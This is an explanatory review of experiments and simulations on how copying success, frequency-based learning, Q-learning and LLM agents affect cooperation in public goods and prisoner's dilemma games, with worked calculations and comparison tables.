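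Part of the gap in the simulation arises because frequency-based groups restart cooperation about twice as often after it has collapsed, which has little to do with copying defectors. After everyone in a group has defected, a frequency-based player cooperates with probability 0.64 × 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.35, or 23%. A success-based player who sees two other defectors has nothing new to copy, and the researchers assumed that it then switches only 1% of the time. Its probability of cooperating is 0.64 × 0.16 + 0.36 × 0.01, or 11%. The assumed 1% looks low beside the Plön experiment, where people tried something that none of their neighbours was doing around 30% of the time. If real success-based learners experiment that often, the simulation exaggerates the difference.

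The split between the two kinds of learner may also help explain why analyses of people on networks find so little response to earnings. If only a minority look at success, averaging over everyone can hide their response. Van den Berg and colleagues raise this objection to Lamba's 2014 study of 14 Indian villages, which found neither conformism nor copying of success but treated all the villagers as following the same rule.

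### The same game in China and Britain

In *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, Molleman and Gächter (2018) repeated the design with 320 people in China and 220 in Britain. They kept the payoffs and the price of information from the first part of the earlier experiment, but the computer formed new groups after every five rounds.

Cooperators and defectors again reacted differently to information. Cooperators responded to how many others had cooperated, but defectors on average did not. A separate analysis found that people copied the majority disproportionately in a coordination game but not in the social dilemma. People who asked to see earnings more often also cooperated less (p = 0.003), which agrees with the earlier result.

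At group level, however, Molleman and Gächter found no link between cooperation and what the members looked at. They attribute this mostly to the games lasting only five rounds, which left little time for differences to build up. The comparison between countries doesn't suggest a link either. In the dilemma, Chinese participants asked for information in 55% of rounds and British participants in 39%, and the Chinese requests included earnings more often (56% against 44%). Yet earnings didn't differ systematically between the two countries, so cooperation probably didn't differ much either. The claim that looking at success lowers cooperation in whole groups therefore still depends heavily on the eight success-based groups in the original experiment.

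People also looked at different information in different games. In the dilemma, 46% of information requests were for the choices of all four others. When people's earnings didn't depend on anyone else's choice, the figure fell to 9%, and most people looked at earnings instead. This makes sense under Schlag's argument, because another person's income is a reliable guide only if the same action would earn you the same amount.

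### Changing what everyone sees

In those experiments, people chose which information to look at. If the experimenter decides what appears on the screen, personality differences should average out between treatments.

In *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, Nikiforakis (2010) showed some groups what each member had contributed and others what each member had earned. Cooperation was significantly lower in the groups that saw earnings, although all groups had the same incentives.

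*Contribution and Payoff Feedback in Public Good Experiments with Punishment* (Nikiforakis, 2007) describes a smaller version of the experiment. Forty-eight students in Britain played in twelve fixed groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, each student received 20 units and chose how many to put into a common pot, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit contributed. Students could then pay 1 unit to take 2 away from another member.

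Everyone knew the group's total, so both kinds of screen gave the same information. If the group had contributed 40 units, a member who earned 36 must have contributed nothing, and a member who earned 16 must have contributed all 20. Even so, contributions stayed at around half of what people had when the screen showed contributions, but when it showed earnings, they fell in every round after the second. The groups that saw earnings started slightly higher, so a lower start can't explain the decline.

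Two groups with similar first-round contributions and similar amounts of punishment in the first two rounds illustrate the contrast. By the third round, everyone in the group that saw contributions was giving all 20 units, and everyone still did in the last round. In the group that saw earnings, the average contribution was 12.25 units in the third round and 0.5 in the last. But with six groups per treatment, the overall difference was significant only at the 10% level, and only in the second half of the game.

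Copying is only one possible explanation. When people saw each other's earnings, they punished somewhat less often, and their contributions fell about as fast as in groups that couldn't punish at all. Nikiforakis suggests that the form of the feedback coordinates people on a standard. A list of contributions makes it easy to see what members give and who falls short, while a list of earnings encourages people to compare who is ahead. A group's highest earner before punishment is always its lowest contributor, so copying that person would lower contributions, as would a weaker standard.

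In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) varied the information more widely. People could contribute between 0 and 20 units. The experiment gave 288 participants no information about others. Each treatment with information had 48 participants if it concerned effects within the group and 24 if it tested social learning. In every treatment with information, the median contribution fell below 3 units by the last round, and in five of the eight social learning treatments it reached zero. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how successful players behaved. People preferred copying those players, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour.

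Information about others never raised cooperation in this experiment, whether or not it included earnings. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020) also found that cooperation declined more slowly when, by default, people did not learn what others had contributed. They attribute this to what people believed about others' contributions. Seeing that others give little can evidently discourage people even when they have no information about earnings.

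### Learning from one's own earnings

Contributions can also decline without any copying. Someone who starts out unsure how the game works may notice that giving less pays better. Burton-Chellew and West used data from 237 published public goods games to compare this explanation with the idea that disappointed altruists stop giving (*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, 2021). The two explanations predict different patterns of decline, and learning from one's own payoffs fitted the data better.

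Most earlier experiments couldn't separate self-interested learning from conditional cooperation because they showed people both their own earnings and the others' decisions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland and found that self-interested learning mattered more. This agrees with Cimini and Sánchez's finding that reinforcement learning reproduces behaviour on networks.

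Learning of this kind can explain why cooperation declines in general. It is a less natural explanation for the gap between the groups in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment, because everyone saw their own earnings after every round.

### Why copying success can't help inside one group

In all these games, a cooperator and a defector in the same group receive equal amounts from a shared pot, but only the cooperator has contributed to it. Apart from random amounts and punishment, the defector therefore earns more, so people who copy success will copy defection. The experiments support the prediction that copying success erodes cooperation in a mixed group, but they don't test what happens when cooperators cluster.

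On a lattice, players have partly different neighbours, so a cooperator at the edge of a cluster can earn more than the defector next to it. With the payoffs in the table above, the same can happen if people can observe another group. A defector in a group with one cooperator earns 12, while a cooperator in a group with four cooperators earns 28. In general, a cooperator earns more than a defector in another group if the cooperator's group contains at least two more cooperators than the defector's. If the defector earning 12 copied the cooperator earning 28, its earnings would fall to 4 unless others in its group switched as well.

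Even then, the outcome would depend on the copying rule. The cooperative group's one defector earns the most, 48 points, so someone who saw the whole group and copied the highest earner would go on defecting. Someone who instead compared earnings with one random member would be comparing with a cooperator four times out of five.

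## Learning algorithms and language models in the same games

Researchers have also put reinforcement learners, which repeat what has worked well for them, on the same lattices and networks as imitators. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) points out that an imitator must know what others earned, while a reinforcement learner needs only its own reward. Unlike an imitator, a learner can also start cooperating when all its neighbours defect.

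### One step of Q-learning

Most of the lattice studies use an algorithm called Q-learning. Each player keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, it can be in and a column for each of its two actions. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total reward the player can expect if it takes that action in that state and chooses well afterwards. The player normally takes the action with the higher value in its current row, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps testing both.

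After each round, the player updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state).

The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest experience, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to future payoffs.

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) define a player's state as the number of its neighbours who cooperated in the last round. Their game has T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, which makes it a donation game with a benefit 11 times the cost. The reward is the average payoff per neighbour, and the learning parameters are α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

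Suppose a player has four neighbours, two of whom cooperated in the last round. Its row for that state contains 3.00 for cooperating and 2.90 for defecting, so it cooperates. This time three neighbours cooperate and one defects, and the player's reward is (3 × 1 − 0.1)/4 = 0.725. It is now in the state with three cooperating neighbours, where its best value is, say, 3.20. The value of cooperating in the old state becomes

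0.9 × 3.00 + 0.1 × (0.725 + 0.9 × 3.20) = 3.06.

This calculation does not include any neighbour's income. Defecting would have earned the player 0.825, and in this game defection earns 0.1 more than cooperation whatever the neighbours do. Cooperation can therefore earn more on average only if more neighbours tend to cooperate in the rounds when the player does. That can happen if players respond to each other's cooperation, but the gains from such responses come in later rounds. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for 35% of its value, while with γ = 0.7 it counts for 3%. Ku and colleagues found almost no cooperation when γ was 0.7 or lower.

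### Learners and copiers in matched games

Whether learners cooperate more than imitators depends on how the imitators copy. Ku and colleagues' learners kept cooperating part of the time in a game with b/c = 11. Under Fermi copying on Hauert and Szabó's square lattice, cooperators needed a b/c of about 48 to survive. But in Ku and colleagues' game under best-neighbour copying with four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border would earn 2.9 and the defector opposite 1.1, so cooperators would advance.

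Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, tested learners that knew only their own payoff and last action. Each player had up to four neighbours. On a full lattice, cooperation was low but never fell to zero as T rose towards 2, whereas under Fermi copying cooperators soon die out. However, S was 0 in this game, so a player among defectors lost nothing by cooperating, as with Amaral and Javarone's innovators. The result is therefore weak evidence about games in which a cooperator loses by meeting a defector.

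Public goods games on a square lattice, played in overlapping groups of five, allow a closer comparison. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Q-learners begin to contribute at a substantially lower multiplier than Fermi copiers. It bases this on *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), which ran both kinds of player on a lattice.

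At higher multipliers, Fermi copiers seem to cooperate more than Q-learners. In *MAPPO-LCR* (2025), Fermi copiers settled at about 76% cooperation with a multiplier of 4.4, while Q-learners ended in an intermediate mix of cooperation and defection. *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) reports about 68% cooperation for Fermi copiers at 4.3 and a moderate level for Q-learners. In *PPO-ACT* (2025), cooperation among Q-learners fluctuated around 42% at a multiplier of 4.

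These findings are compatible, because learners may start cooperating under harsher conditions and still cooperate less under mild ones. The learners may also have had different information. In the 2024 study, they could see whether most players around them cooperated or defected, but Zheng and colleagues note that most public goods studies let learners base their choices only on their own past actions.

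The results for Q-learning don't extend to every learning algorithm. In *MAPPO-LCR*, players trained with a neural-network method ended in full defection at the same multiplier of 4.4. They moved towards full cooperation only when the researchers added a reward for local cooperation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-GCC*, similarly increase cooperators' payoffs by a factor that is largest when half the population cooperates. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, base part of the reward on a player's reputation, which rises whenever the player cooperates. Cooperation increased with the weight on reputation, but at full weight the game's payoffs no longer counted. These studies show how to train players to cooperate, but because they changed the rewards, their cooperative results don't show whether the original game favours cooperation.

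Learners also don't seem to rely on clusters as imitators do. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns, and the 2024 study found clusters of cooperators under Fermi copying but no apparent ones under Q-learning. Du and colleagues did see clusters, but less compact ones than form under imitation. Ku and colleagues also calculated the level of cooperation without using players' positions, and the result followed the same trend as their simulations. But the calculation takes the players' preferences from those simulations, so it doesn't explain how the preferences arose.

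Zheng and colleagues report that studies that mix two update rules in one population, such as Q-learning and Fermi copying, often find a ratio that produces more cooperation than either rule alone. Mangold and colleagues let players learn when to copy, on a lattice with empty sites and at T = 1.4. When players could only copy their best-paid neighbour or move, cooperation vanished in almost all conditions. When they could also stay and keep their strategy, cooperation survived in more conditions. The players who stayed surrounded the copiers in a cluster and reduced the copiers' contact with defectors.

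Zheng and colleagues also review the ultimatum game. In one study, two Q-learners took turns as proposer and responder and chose among a low share, exactly half and a high share. Fair offers became common when the players learned slowly and gave weight to future payoffs. Responders lost some income at first by refusing low offers, but earned more later because proposers raised their offers. In a second study, on a lattice, another version of Q-learning led to fairer offers than imitation did. Neither study built fairness in by setting p = q.

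### How many neighbours a learner can handle

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12, adding the nearest first, and found the most cooperation with three. Players with three neighbours cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15, which implies cooperation in roughly 29% of rounds. With one neighbour, they cooperated only when they moved at random. With 12, they cooperated for a single round at a time, and their switching rate implies cooperation in about 7% of rounds.

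They argue that players with too few neighbours lack useful information, while players with too many can't learn from all of it. With 12 neighbours, a player's table has 13 rows and 26 values, and some rows rarely come up. A higher learning rate lets a player learn more from a few visits to a row. In support of their explanation, raising the rate increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods and reduced it in small ones.

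Having more neighbours affects the information players get, but it also weakens each player's influence on the others. A player's own move changes the share of cooperators that a neighbour sees by one third if everyone has three neighbours, and by only one twelfth if everyone has 12. One could separate the two effects by giving players 12 partners but telling them only whether most had cooperated.

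Small neighbourhoods can also limit reciprocity, because each player draws its own neighbours. If these draws are independent and each player has one neighbour, the chance that a player's neighbour is also watching it is only one in four, so most players could not reciprocate at all.

On scale-free networks, players with four neighbours cooperated most and hubs almost never cooperated. Under proportional imitation, by contrast, hubs sustain cooperation. The difference may arise partly because Ku and colleagues average payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them up.

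Son and colleagues also found less cooperation among learners with many neighbours. Their 32 players used small neural networks to estimate the Q-values and played a donation game with b/c = 5 against randomly chosen neighbours. Each player could see its opponent's last move. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the chance of a link between any two players was above 20% (about six neighbours each). Defection was less common on sparse networks with long paths between players.

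More information did not always help these learners either. When players could choose any partner but knew only that partner's last move, telling them who the partner was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Defectors could then pick out the players who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. When players knew the partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50%.

Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds, far more than people play in experiments. Three neighbours may be best for a learner with that much practice but not for people.

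### Language models in the Zaragoza experiment

In all these simulations, a researcher chose how players learn or copy, but a large language model can play from a description of the game alone. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) replaced the people in the Zaragoza experiment with language models, using the same payoffs, lattice and hub network.

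They tested nine models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, a version of each with altered safety training, Llama 4, two DeepSeek models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. The original models came out between late 2023 and spring 2025, at least a year before the study appeared in June 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Each player was a separate copy of the model. In every round it was shown its neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round, with earnings adjusted for the number of neighbours. The instructions called the two actions green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

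The models differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Qwen3 cooperated most. Llama 4 came closest to people on the lattice, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the rest of the study. The table compares Llama 4 with the human players. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Condition | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
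|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Hubs, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Hubs, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

At group level, Llama 4 behaved much like people. Cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, and with fixed neighbours it followed a similar path on both networks. The match on the lattice partly reflects selection, because the researchers picked the model that fitted best there. On the hub network, which is a fairer test, Llama 4 cooperated nine percentage points less than people.

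On the lattice, the model's players were far too similar to one another. Their cooperation rates had a spread of 6.9 points, less than half the spread among people. If every player had cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1%, the spread over 51 rounds would still have been about 6.4 points. On the hub network, the model's spread was close to the human one, probably because players with different numbers of neighbours faced different situations.

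Llama 4 also reacted to its neighbours differently from people. When it had just cooperated on the lattice, its probability of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 percentage points, averaged across the possible numbers of cooperating neighbours. Replacing 20% of the players with ones that chose at random reduced the difference to 25 points. A model can therefore reproduce a group's level of cooperation for reasons that don't apply to people, and it may predict wrongly once the payoffs or the information change. The comparison only covers reactions to neighbours' actions, so it doesn't show whether Llama 4 copied neighbours who earned more.

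### When users switch to the more successful agent

Copying can also determine which AI agents people use. If one person's assistant earns more than another's, the second person may switch to the same model or give their own assistant the same instructions. This can happen even if the agents themselves never copy one another. The studies below model this process without spatial structure, so any agent can meet any other and any agent can be copied.

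In Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, language models wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, following instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. A model then turned the strategies into code. Twelve agents played each other in pairs for 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and drew a new strategy of their type for each match. A Moran process, with total payoff as fitness, then ran until only one type remained. With strategies from ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, aggressive agents usually died out when the three types started in equal numbers.

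Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four models released in 2025 and 2026. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models received the standard instructions. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
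| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that cooperative agents won more often than either other type in ten of twelve combinations of model and instructions. The low number of wins by aggressive agents is more informative, because neutral and cooperative strategies almost always cooperated with each other, so luck largely decided which of the two won.

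Aggressive agents did badly because their partners could retaliate. With GPT-5.4 Mini and an equal start, an aggressive agent earned about 1.06 per round on average and a cooperative one about 2.26. Defection would have earned more in a single round, but over 1,000 rounds an aggressive agent lost far more from retaliation than it had gained. Errors weaken this protection because they can set off retaliation between two cooperative agents. The instructions also affected the results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the problem as a real-world story, aggressive agents won 24% of runs from an equal start and 77% in the harshest condition.

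Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who could each choose a model and tell it to act selfishly or for the collective good. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models from late 2025 and early 2026. The models' strategies played for 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64. Users then copied each other's models and instructions using the Fermi rule. With β = 1 and payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, even the largest possible payoff difference gave a copying probability of only 73%. Occasional random changes kept all the options available.

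The three games were a public goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that regrows. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
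|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The researchers suggest that small groups helped because some consisted entirely of collective agents and did very well. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, one in sixteen random groups of four contains only collective agents, but a group of 64 almost never does.

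In the public goods game, however, players in larger groups also had less incentive to contribute. The multiplier was 2 for both group sizes, so a contribution of 1 returned 0.5 to the contributor in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperation might have fared better in large groups if the researchers had raised the multiplier to keep this return the same.

Both 2026 studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, with very different results. In the pairwise game, its aggressive strategies almost never took over from an equal start. In groups of 64, users who told it to be selfish made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the game about preventing a disaster. The studies differed in their selection rules and in the chance to retaliate. An agent in the pairwise game can punish the partner who defected, but in a group of 64 it sees only how many others cooperated, and withdrawing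 its own contribution hurts everyone.
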